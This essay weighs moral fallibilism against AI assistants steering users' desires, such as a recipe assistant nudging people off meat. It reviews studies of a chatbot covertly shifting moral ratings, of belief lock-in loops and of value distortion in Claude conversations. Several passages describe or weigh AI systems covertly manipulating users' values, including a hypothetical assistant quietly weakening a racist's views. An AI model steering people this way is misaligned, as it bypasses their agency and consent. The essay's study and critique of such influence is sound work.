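Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that we are probably taking part in a moral catastrophe, as people in 1800 were with slavery. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which responsibility is widespread. Responsibility for slavery was widespread because even people who owned no slaves bought what slaves produced. Williams addresses the article to fellow moral realists, who can believe that a whole society is wrong.

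The main argument is inductive. Almost every society we know of has oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. We are similarly confident in our values, so we probably have serious blind spots too. Williams adds that a generation with no moral blind spots would probably have parents with very few, but Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

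Someone might object that the argument uses our values to judge past societies and then gives us reason to doubt those values, but this does little to weaken it. If our values are right, most past societies made terrible mistakes and we have to explain why we should be an exception, and if our values are wrong, we are already making mistakes. A better objection is that we have advantages the Romans lacked, such as a free press, mass education and a record of earlier mistakes. These are good reasons to expect fewer blind spots, but they are also the means of correction that the fallibilist wants to protect.

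Williams's second argument does not rely on history. Suppose that for each of fifteen practices, such as our treatment of prisoners or our response to world poverty, we are 95% confident that it is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, our confidence that none of the practices is catastrophically wrong should be 0.95^15, or about 46%. One of Williams's examples is the slaughter of about a hundred million pigs a year in the United States. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year.

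The 46% figure depends heavily on the assumption that our chances of being wrong about each practice are independent. If a single flaw in our thinking would make us wrong about either all fifteen practices or none, our confidence that we are right about all of them should stay at 95%. Williams thinks the true figure is probably lower than 46%, because there are more than fifteen ways to go wrong and many of them exclude one another. For example, punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently would both be mistakes, but we can't be making both at once.

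This argument shows less about steering than it may seem to. If a company is 95% confident in its view on a question, then by the fallibilist's inequality it should refrain from steering its users toward that view only if *L*, the loss from an uncorrected mistake, is more than nineteen times *G*. If it steers them on fifteen such questions, it is probably wrong about at least one. But if the gains and losses simply add up, steering on all fifteen is worthwhile whenever steering on each of them is.

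Moral questions may affect one another, and people often discover a moral mistake by noticing that it conflicts with something else they care about. If an assistant has steered only people's desire for meat, they can still draw on their independent views about cruelty and fairness. If it has also shaped those views to fit, fewer conflicts will arise. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger for an assistant that shapes desires in general than for one that changes a single taste.

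Williams concludes that societies should treat intellectual progress as an urgent moral task and stay flexible enough to act on what they learn. The article's example of what not to do is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to prevent a civil war. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment on the subject. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have turned out to be wrong. The amendment was an attempt to lock in slavery, but it would have left people free to hate slavery, and a future generation might have found a way around it.

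### Five minutes with a chatbot

All this matters only if AI systems can change people's moral outlook. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as one about a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. They rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment the person deserved. After each scenario they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the scenario again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time.

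In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. If the first rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it brought up harms and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four, the control conversations, a second chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

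Among the 47 people who completed the study, the ratings the chatbot tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. The ratings it tried to raise, which came from 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The control ratings hardly changed, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way anyway because of regression to the mean. Somebody who rates a scenario 8 on a bad morning will probably rate it lower next time, because the first rating was unusually high. The control group's average would not show this, because it combines high ratings that drift down with low ratings that drift up.

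To deal with this, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those below it. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, but the ratings the chatbot tried to change did. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the following two weeks, the control ratings that had begun above 5 fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it may also mean that the control group was catching up. The obvious test is to compare each group's first rating with its last, and they don't report this for the split groups. They do report that an overall index of persuasion was higher than in the control condition after two weeks.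 But the index counts every move towards the middle as a success for the chatbot, while in the control condition upward and downward moves tend to cancel out.

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. The control conversations were about cats and dogs, so the study can't separate the effect of the chatbot's hidden aim from the effect of thinking about a scenario for five minutes. The chatbot offered considerations that participants could weigh, so this was not a pure case of steering, but it chose those considerations to push people in a direction it concealed.

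The study measured judgments rather than desires. Ratings of deserved punishment, which are closer to what people want to happen, changed much less. After two weeks, the overall effect on these ratings had disappeared, although people whom the chatbot had made stricter thought more punishment was deserved.

A chatbot like this one would have made slave-owning Philadelphia Quakers in 1738 think worse of slavery, but it would also have made Benjamin Lay less opposed to it. The average opinion might well have improved. It is unclear whether abolition would have come sooner, because the history suggests that it needed both many people who were mildly uncomfortable with slavery and a few who could think about little else.

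### How a false belief can feed on itself

Lock-in might also happen without anyone trying to steer people's desires. AI models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and developers train the next models on what people then write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to show how this loop could make a whole population confident of something false.

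In the model, *N* agents, one AI system and *N* − 1 people, try to estimate an unknown number, μ. At each step, every agent takes a new measurement of μ. The measurements are correct on average but include random error. An agent that used only its own measurements would average them, and the average would get closer to μ over time. For a realist, μ could stand for the answer to a moral question, and a measurement for an experience or intuition that bears on it.

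The agents also learn from one another. A table of numbers, the trust matrix, records how much weight each agent gives to every other agent's stated belief. A weight of 0 means ignoring the belief, and 1 means treating it as being as reliable as it claims to be. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. The people do not talk to each other. At each step, an agent combines its own measurements with the beliefs it has heard, and its confidence goes up accordingly:

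a person's confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₂ × the AI's confidence,

the AI's confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₁ × the people's confidence, added up.

This procedure mistakenly counts the same opinion twice. Suppose Ann tells the AI what she thinks, and the AI takes it into account. When Ann then asks the AI for its view, she hears partly her own opinion, but she treats it as independent support and becomes more confident. The AI learns from her increased confidence, becomes more confident itself, and passes this on to everyone, even though no one has any new evidence.

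Whether this gets out of hand depends on what happens to a bit of extra confidence as it goes round the loop. If the AI gains one unit of confidence, each person gains λ₂ units. The AI then gains λ₁λ₂ units back from each of the *N* − 1 people, so one unit has become (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is less than 1, the echo dies away, and everyone's belief approaches the truth. The echo grows without limit if

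(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101 and the condition is 100λ₁λ₂ > 1. If both weights are 0.1, the left side is exactly 1, so lock-in begins when both are just above 0.1, even though people then still discount what the AI tells them almost tenfold. If both weights are 0.2, the left side is 4, and each trip round the loop quadruples the extra confidence. After ten trips, it has grown about a millionfold. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence. The population ends up certain of an answer that depends on the random errors in its earliest measurements, and Qiu and colleagues prove that this answer is false with probability 1.

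The model assumes that everyone keeps collecting sound evidence. Steering might make matters worse by removing people's interest in collecting any. But the model also leaves out fact-checking, conversations between people, and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

The lock-in condition also need not hold for a large population, even one of a hundred million users. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. Suppose the AI gives the whole population's opinion the same weight as one person's, so that λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1). The condition then becomes λ₂ > 1, however large *N* is, so lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. It seems quite likely that some people will do so on factual questions, but it is less clear how many will on moral ones.

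Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people. Each began with a belief about a topic from a Reddit discussion forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", which the same model played. They regarded it as an expert, but it got its views from them. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. In a simulation about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions were divided at first but clustered at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds. Because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, the result shows how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

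For evidence about real people, they used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how far apart the users' concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts about morality, politics and religion.

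The results were mixed. The variety of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts, but results on other measures were less consistent for one of those dates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of the six results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The study also measured what people discussed, not what they believed, and people who use a chatbot for fewer kinds of task will mention fewer concepts even if their moral views are just as varied.

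### Assistants that hold people to their past

A personal assistant might slow moral change even if it pushed each user only towards that user's own values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this possibility at Google DeepMind. In their model, *V* stands for a user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* for the values that best suit the user's social environment. At each step, the assistant updates its picture:

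new *M* = *M* + *m*(*V* − *M*),

where *m* is how quickly it learns. The user's values change too:

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + the influence of friends + random exploration.

The term with *α* is the assistant's influence, which pulls users towards its picture of them. Because that picture is always a little out of date, the assistant pulls users towards their past selves. The term with *w* is what users learn from their surroundings.

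If the environment changes at a steady rate, users trail it by (1 + *α*/*m*)/*w* steps. In the standard settings that Tomašev and colleagues use, *α* and *m* are both 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, so users are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. The delay grows with the assistant's influence and shrinks if the assistant learns faster. Users may not notice the delay, because they judge the assistant by how well it matches them, and it can match them closely while both are out of date.

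This is a drag on change but not a freeze, because users still change as fast as their environment does, only later. The effect is worse if the environment itself depends on what people value, as laws and institutions do. Let *κ* be how strongly institutions respond to people's values. The environment then changes at the speed that outside forces alone would produce, divided by

1 + (*κ*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*m*).

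If *κ* is also 0.05, society changes at half that speed without assistants and at a third of it with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation" because people hold back their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

Steering more closely resembles another version of the model, in which the developer gives the assistant fixed values and the assistant pulls every user towards them. For example, two communities' circumstances might suit opposite values, +1 and −1, while the developer's target is 0. If the developer's pull is as strong as what people learn from their surroundings, and the communities have no contact, they end up at +0.5 and −0.5. The difference between them is halved for as long as the pull continues. If the environment keeps changing, the equations imply that users' values change only half as fast, so they fall further behind every year.

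*E* represents the values that help people to get on in their society, so a realist shouldn't mistake it for moral truth. By that measure, Benjamin Lay was badly maladapted to Pennsylvania in 1738 and a contented slave-owner was doing well. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims for their measure and that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral duty. They also admit that the model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights. An assistant that held people to their old values might protect them from harmful change.

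The equations are still useful if *E* stands for a fixed moral truth that people gradually learn about. In that case, an assistant that only follows its users delays them, but they still reach the truth because its model of them eventually catches up. An assistant with its own target gets them there sooner if the target is correct, but if it is mistaken, they fall short of the truth for as long as the assistant keeps steering them. So the equations support premise 3 only against a steerer who has the wrong target and doesn't revise it. They also assume that people feel some pull towards moral truth (*w* is greater than 0), which evolutionary debunkers doubt.

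### Whether leaving values open leads anywhere good

Values can change greatly for the worse, as German values did between 1925 and 1935. If AI assistants had existed then and had held Germans to their earlier values, they might have saved millions of lives. A fallibilist who wants to keep values open to change has to accept the risk that they will get worse.

Anderson's test offers a partial answer. The Nazis spread their values through propaganda and silenced their opponents, which is not a way of correcting mistakes. Keeping values open means protecting the processes that do correct mistakes, so it doesn't require welcoming every change equally. Steering fails the same test even when it moves people in the right direction, because it would work just as easily in the wrong direction.

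But even good processes may work very slowly. If Brown is right that a lasting campaign against slavery arose only once, people in ancient Rome would have had to wait nearly two thousand years for one. This makes *G* much larger than the fallibilist would like. The rarity of such campaigns also suggests that moral progress depends on unusual conditions that are easy to disrupt, which makes *L* larger as well. Because the rarity of abolition is a reason to think both are large, it favours restraint less clearly than it first seems to.

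A defender of steering can also say that lock-in would be good if the values were true. Nobody wants the wrongness of slavery to remain an open question forever. If we ignore timing and treat the two possible mistakes as equally bad, locking in a current value is better when it is more likely to be right than the value people would eventually reach if left free to change their minds. The current view that slavery is wrong is extremely likely to be right, and the view people would eventually reach may be less likely to be right because societies sometimes go backwards. The objection therefore succeeds for a few moral claims that people have tested thoroughly.

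There is also the least need to steer people toward those claims, since almost everybody already accepts them. The steerer has much less reason for confidence on a question such as eating meat, where steering would change a great many desires. Locking in an entire outlook is riskier still, because it would include the mistakes Williams thinks we have not yet noticed.

A law can establish a true moral principle and still contain a moral mistake. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, is very hard to repeal, and most people are glad it is. But it made an exception for the punishment of crime, which Southern states used for decades to hire out prisoners, most of them Black, to private employers. Because the amendment entrenched a law without changing what people wanted, some people still hated convict leasing and campaigned against it. If an AI assistant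 had made everyone content with the amendment as written, they would have been content with the exception too.

### Training AI to follow moral progress

To prevent AI systems from holding people to the values of one period, developers might train them to keep up with moral progress, or even to anticipate it. Tianyi Qiu, who later worked on the lock-in model, had already tried this with other colleagues in *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They collected 38 gigabytes of historical texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained two language models for each of the nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of the time.

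They then set three tasks for AI systems that learned from these stand-ins century by century. The first was to keep up with people's values as they changed, and the second was to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI system also influenced the stand-ins, and the researchers measured whether the stand-ins' values still developed as they had in history. To compare values, they asked the models more than 5,000 questions and summarised the answers as scores on nineteen scales.

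Some of the AI systems learned the values of each century in turn, while others extended past trends into the future. Neither approach was clearly better. On the third task, the best system that extended trends scored 38.96 and the best that did not scored 38.65. Systems that extended trends in a straight line usually did worse than those that used a more complicated method. The researchers call these results exploratory and say that their stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts were in English.

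The researchers deliberately made no assumption about which direction moral progress takes, so an AI system scores well for being close to the values of later centuries, whatever those values are. A realist cannot accept this as a measure of moral progress, because later values can be worse. The measure would also have been a poor guide when guidance mattered most. The Atlantic slave trade grew for most of the period from 1500 to the late 1700s, so an AI system that extended the trend in 1750 might well have predicted, and then encouraged, still wider acceptance of slavery. To avoid this, it would have had to notice that a few eccentric Quakers were right before their views became a trend.

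Tomašev and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call adaptive alignment. The assistant reduces its influence when its users' values no longer suit their environment and restores it once those values have adapted. In their simulation of a sudden social change, this frees users from outdated values, and it works better if the assistant also updates its model of them more quickly. But the assistant has to know how far its users' values are from those that suit their environment, and they acknowledge that a real system could only estimate this indirectly.

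A realist version would be harder to build, because the assistant would need a way to measure how far its users were from the moral truth. Historical texts can't provide one, since they record what people believed, not whether they were right. A developer could label some changes in the record as progress and others as decline, but the labels would depend on the developer's own moral views, which could be mistaken.

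## The case for cultivating good desires despite uncertainty

A developer who decides that some desires are better than others may be mistaken. Defenders of cultivation can accept this and still think that people should encourage the desires they believe to be good. Parents, teachers and doctors do so every day without any guarantee of being right. If they all stopped, other influences would still shape people's desires.

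### Leaving desires alone is also a choice

The recipe assistant has to list its recipes in some order. Alphabetical order puts bacon before lentils, and listing the most popular dishes first strengthens existing habits, which decades of advertising did much to shape. If the developer believes that one influence is better than another, it seems odd to default to alphabetical order.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) generalize this objection in *Constructive Alignment*. Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that people form preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions, rather than merely revealing fixed preferences through their choices. Any system that structures these activities therefore affects what people come to want. Their evidence includes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering what people saw changed the emotions they expressed. Kanwal and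 Tran conclude that developers should govern their systems' influence because they cannot eliminate it.

Moral preferences also vary when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to be simplifying how they decided, and others to be answering partly at random.

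Injustice shapes desires too. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described "adaptive preferences", which people adjust, without noticing, to fit what they can get. He illustrated the idea with Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity. Insisting on leaving their earlier desires alone would have protected the effects of poverty.

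The fallibilist can answer much of this without giving up restraint. Restraint forbids steering but not all influence, so the developer could shuffle the recipes or let users choose the order. Either option would still influence people, but it wouldn't push a hundred million of them towards one company's answer to a moral question.

Nussbaum's example is also more consistent with restraint than it first seems. The programme gave the women information and a chance to discuss it, and they came to want more because they saw reasons to. Steering is more like what happened to the fox, since steered users also acquire a preference through a process they don't notice.

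Not all adaptive preferences are bad. Nussbaum points out that children who wish they could fly like birds eventually drop the wish, and are probably better off. She distinguishes harmful from sensible adaptation using an account of what people need to live well, and that account could be wrong in places. The literature on adaptive preferences gives good reasons to question people's existing desires, but somebody still has to judge which desires are bad.

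The objection is strongest when existing influences favor one side. Meat producers can advertise and pigs have no way to counter them, so listing recipes in random order still leaves meat with an advantage. A developer who thinks this is unfair can openly argue against the advertisements, though that may well change fewer desires than steering would.

### Moral claims that are hard to doubt

Almost everybody is sure that it is bad to enjoy torturing cats. They have much less reason to be sure of premise 4 of the fallibilist argument, which depends on guesses about how long moral mistakes last. When a very secure belief conflicts with a set of less secure ones, it is usually reasonable to give up at least one of the less secure ones. So if the fallibilist argument implied that nobody should discourage cruelty for fun, that would be a good reason to reject it.

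The fallibilist's own inequality also supports cultivating good desires. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that cruelty for fun isn't bad, restraint has the better expected result only if *L*, the loss from an uncorrected mistake, is more than 999 times *G*, the gain from improving sooner. Premise 3 doesn't help the fallibilist either, because changing one sadist's desires leaves everyone else free to discuss cruelty. A fallibilist can still object to altering the sadist's mind without permission, but this objection has little to do with the chance of error.

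Restraint does not require tolerating everything people want to do. Heyd's *Education to toleration* places the things we should tolerate between things nobody should ever tolerate, such as violence and cruelty, and things nobody should object to, such as racial differences.

The fallibilist can concede all this and reply that we can often be surer of a principle than of how it applies. People who agree that cruelty for fun is bad may disagree about whether fox-hunting, boxing or humiliating contestants on television is cruel. Suppose a company is 99.9% sure of the principle and 80% sure that a particular desire falls under it. It can then be only about 80% sure that the desire is bad for this reason, and restraint is the better choice if *L* is more than about four times *G*.

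The case against eating meat has the same structure. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a trivial pleasure, but people disagree about whether buying a bacon sandwich does that. A company that wants to change the desires of a hundred million people will nearly always rely on a similarly disputed application of a widely accepted principle.

### How children learn to want things

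Parents teach a child to share before the child can assess the arguments for sharing. They praise sharing and discourage grabbing until, with luck, the child shares gladly. Aristotle thought people acquire good character in roughly this way. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building, and that the habits they form when young make a very great difference. For Aristotle, a person of good character also enjoys acting well, so moral training has to change what people enjoy.

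Aristotle also thought that arguments do little for people who have not had this training. He compared a student's mind to soil that a farmer has to prepare before sowing. If someone who has never enjoyed sharing can't see what is good about it, then people may need certain desires before they can appreciate certain moral reasons. Premise 3 holds that large-scale steering weakens the means of finding moral mistakes, but on Aristotle's account a good upbringing provides some of those means.

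Heyd agrees that moral education is often intolerant by nature, but explains why parents may treat children in ways that others may not treat adults. We tolerate adults whose views we think wrong because we respect their capacity to make choices and live by them. Children don't yet have that capacity, and the main purpose of educating them is to create it, which requires some paternalistic authority. A company can't use this argument to justify steering adults who already have the capacity.

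Children also have many teachers. A hundred million children learn from parents who disagree about religion, food and money, and later they meet one another. If some parents teach something false, children from other families may notice. Now suppose every family used the same AI tutor, with one view of what children should enjoy. The tutor might be kinder and more patient than most parents, but every child would learn its mistakes. The fallibilist can therefore object to such a tutor without objecting to parents.

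Aristotle's defense of slavery shows why variety matters. He argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. His upbringing may have helped him appreciate moral reasons, but it did not help him appreciate the reasons against slavery, and students with the same upbringing would have been badly placed to correct him.

### Whether restraint undermines itself

The fallibilist relies on moral claims too. Premise 4 compares a lasting mistake with a delayed improvement, so in the case of meat it requires a judgment about how much the animals killed during the delay matter. If killing a pig were as bad as killing a person, the delay would be appalling. The fallibilist may be wrong about this, and may also overestimate how important it is that people can correct their moral mistakes. A critic can therefore ask why a company should let one fallible moral view, restraint, determine how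 it treats a hundred million people, but not another, vegetarianism.

Restraint is itself a moral view that could be false, so a fallibilist who thought that nobody may act on such a view couldn't defend it. But the fallibilist claims only that some ways of acting on a false view do more lasting damage than others, which is largely a factual claim. If a developer wrongly refrains from steering people away from meat, many people can still object, including angry vegetarians, whereas if the developer wrongly steers them, fewer people will care enough to complain. A mistaken decision to refrain is therefore easier to discover than a mistaken decision to steer, though this doesn't prove that restraint is right.

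A consistent fallibilist must also be open to revising the policy of restraint. A permanent worldwide ban on shaping desires would resemble the Corwin Amendment, which was meant to lock in slavery.

The objection also applies to the desires that restraint depends on. People are more likely to find their moral mistakes if they are curious and willing to listen to their opponents, so a fallibilist has a reason to cultivate these attitudes. According to Heyd, liberal education already does something similar, offering children particular moral principles only cautiously and putting more effort into teaching autonomy, critical thinking, respect and tolerance.

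These values are not neutral, since parents who want their daughter to accept the family's religion without question may lose something they care about if her school makes her curious about other religions. The fallibilist can reply that a curious person is well placed to ask whether curiosity is overrated, whereas someone who has lost all interest in meat is less likely to ask whether eating it was fine. This reply is fairly good, though it won't satisfy the parents.

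### Limits on changing people's preferences

Kanwal and Tran try to work out which changes in preferences are acceptable if AI systems can't avoid causing some. They think a system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only within five constraints, which they do not claim are the only possible ones:

- Inner coherence: the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
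- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period in question, the person should not reject the way things went.
- Bounded influence: the system should not change preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

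They express bounded influence mathematically. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance, at time *t*, between the preferences people are expected to have with the system and those they would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The constraint is

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, with Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every time *t*,

where *B* is the total budget for influence and *δ* is the largest difference allowed at any one time. Suppose a user's taste for meat would stay at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the assistant. If *δ* is 0.1, the assistant may lower it to 0.7 but no further, however slowly it goes.

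The other constraints restrict the recipe assistant less than one might expect. Reflective endorsement depends on the preferences people end up with, and successfully steered users end up content. Epistemic integrity applies only to factual beliefs, and the assistant can steer people without telling them anything false. Inner coherence may even make moral mistakes harder to find, since an inner conflict led Mill to doubt Bentham's theory.

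Bounded influence also protects users only as individuals. If the assistant lowers every user's taste for meat by 0.1, it stays within the limit for each user but shifts the whole population in the same direction. Kanwal and Tran recognise that influence is harder to govern when users affect one another, and leave the problem for later work.

They also recognise that limits on influence can be too strict. They criticise an earlier proposal that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences being considered. Inaction always passes this test, so a system that followed it would probably do nothing most of the time. Their own baseline of minimal intervention has a related fault. If a system helps someone quit smoking who would otherwise have continued, every further year without tobacco uses up more of the budget for influence, even though the person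 is delighted to have quit.

Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction, discrimination and violence, where intervening may protect people's agency. But choosing a different baseline requires deciding which existing desires are harmful. They say their framework makes such moral commitments explicit, but do not claim that it removes the need for them.

Empowerment under uncertainty should appeal most to a fallibilist of the five constraints, because it keeps options open. It addresses uncertainty about what a person wants, but a fallibilist is also uncertain whether those desires are good.

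### Moral learning and value distortion

An assistant can change someone's values by helping them learn, so any test of bad influence has to distinguish it from learning. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do this and applied it to 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

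One language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then used a four-point scale, from "none" to "severe", to rate the rest for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of this model's ratings were within one point.

Conversations had a high potential to distort users' value judgments when users left those judgments to Claude, for example by repeatedly asking whether they were good people and accepting its verdict. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. When value judgments were at risk, users nearly always asked for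 Claude's moral verdict and rarely disagreed with it.

Sharma and colleagues looked separately for distortion that had actually happened. They counted a value judgment as distorted only if the user adopted a value because of the AI and later regretted or disowned it for that reason. They counted it as "genuine moral learning" if the user reflected on what the AI said and felt the resulting view was their own, even if it was new. By this standard, they found no distorted value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of them and distorted actions in 0.018%.

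They warn that distorted value judgments may still have occurred, because people can regret a change without telling the AI, or can fail to notice it. The second possibility is especially important for steering, because a user whom the recipe assistant has put off meat has no regrets. The test would therefore miss the cases in which steering worked.

The test can also count learning as distortion. Suppose Claude gives a racist good reasons to change their mind, and they do. Later, old friends persuade them to return to their racist views, and they resent Claude for persuading them otherwise. By the study's standard, their values were distorted, but a realist would say they learned something and then lost it. Sharma and colleagues were not trying to measure moral truth, though. They think people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments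 risks disempowering people even if it means well.

The most useful part for a fallibilist is their description of how people learn. They look for users who engage with the AI, push back, and arrive at a position that the users regard as their own. An observer can check for these things during a conversation, without waiting to see whether the user regrets it or knowing which moral view is correct.

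Users' approval is a much worse guide. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. A developer who trains an assistant to please users might therefore teach it to make moral judgments for them.

### Which kinds of cultivation are acceptable

A fallibilist can ask five questions about any attempt to cultivate a desire. Is it done openly? Can anyone reverse it? Has the person consented? Do people hear from a variety of sources? Could the person later reject the desire? The table applies these questions to four cases.

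| Test | Child taught to share | Addict who asks for help | Racist steered without asking | Users steered away from meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reversibility | Mostly | Mostly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Consent | Not yet possible | Yes | No | No |
| Variety of sources | Yes | Yes | Depends on scale | No |
| Can later reject the desire | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |

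The addict is the easiest case, because an AI that refrains from steering desires can still give help that people ask for. But someone giving up heroin may tell the assistant to stop during a craving, so it would be sensible for the two to agree beforehand how the assistant should respond.

Raising children shows that consent isn't always necessary for shaping someone's desires. Parents teach sharing openly, other adults teach other things, and a teenager who decides that sharing is foolish can say so and stop doing it.

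The case of the racist is much harder. Suppose an assistant quietly weakens a user's hatred of an ethnic minority by choosing which stories to tell. The user hasn't agreed to this and would object. By these tests, steering the racist is hardly better than steering people away from meat, but many people would think it justified. They can point out that racial hatred endangers others, and that we can be far more confident that it is bad than that eating meat is bad.

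The fallibilist can reply that a developer may be certain that racial hatred is bad but much less certain that a particular user feels it. A system that searches conversations for racists will also flag novelists writing villains and people arguing about immigration. Governments can protect minorities without changing what racists want, by punishing violence and banning discrimination. These are good reasons to try argument and law first, but they don't show that weakening a violent racist's hatred would be wrong if everything else had failed. The chance of moral error alone probably gives no strong reason against it.

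The assistant that steers users away from meat does badly on every test, but the company could improve it by telling users that lentil dishes come first because the company thinks eating meat is wrong, and by letting them change the order. Many people would leave the order alone out of laziness, so it would still influence them, but they would know whose opinion it reflected and could argue with that opinion. If people also used rival assistants with different moral outlooks, one company's mistake would affect fewer of them.

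Reversibility helps less on its own because someone has to notice the mistake first, as in the example about forgiveness. People who no longer want bacon have little use for a button that restores the old order. A fallibilist should therefore care most about variety of sources and people's ability to reject a desire, because these make mistakes easier to find. Openness also helps people find mistakes. The case for consent would remain strong even if the steerer could not be wrong.

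### What AI developers say about influencing values

Some AI companies have published rules on how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and co-written by Joe Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should influence people by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit their psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. By the constitution's test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Caution is needed partly because an AI that nudges everyone it talks to towards its own views can affect society much more than one person can.

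OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, says that models should help users make their own best decisions and should avoid steering them with an agenda. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason that a fallibilist would recognise: if models acted on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would become an adjudicator of morality.

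OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that promoting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision adds default behaviour for supporting human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

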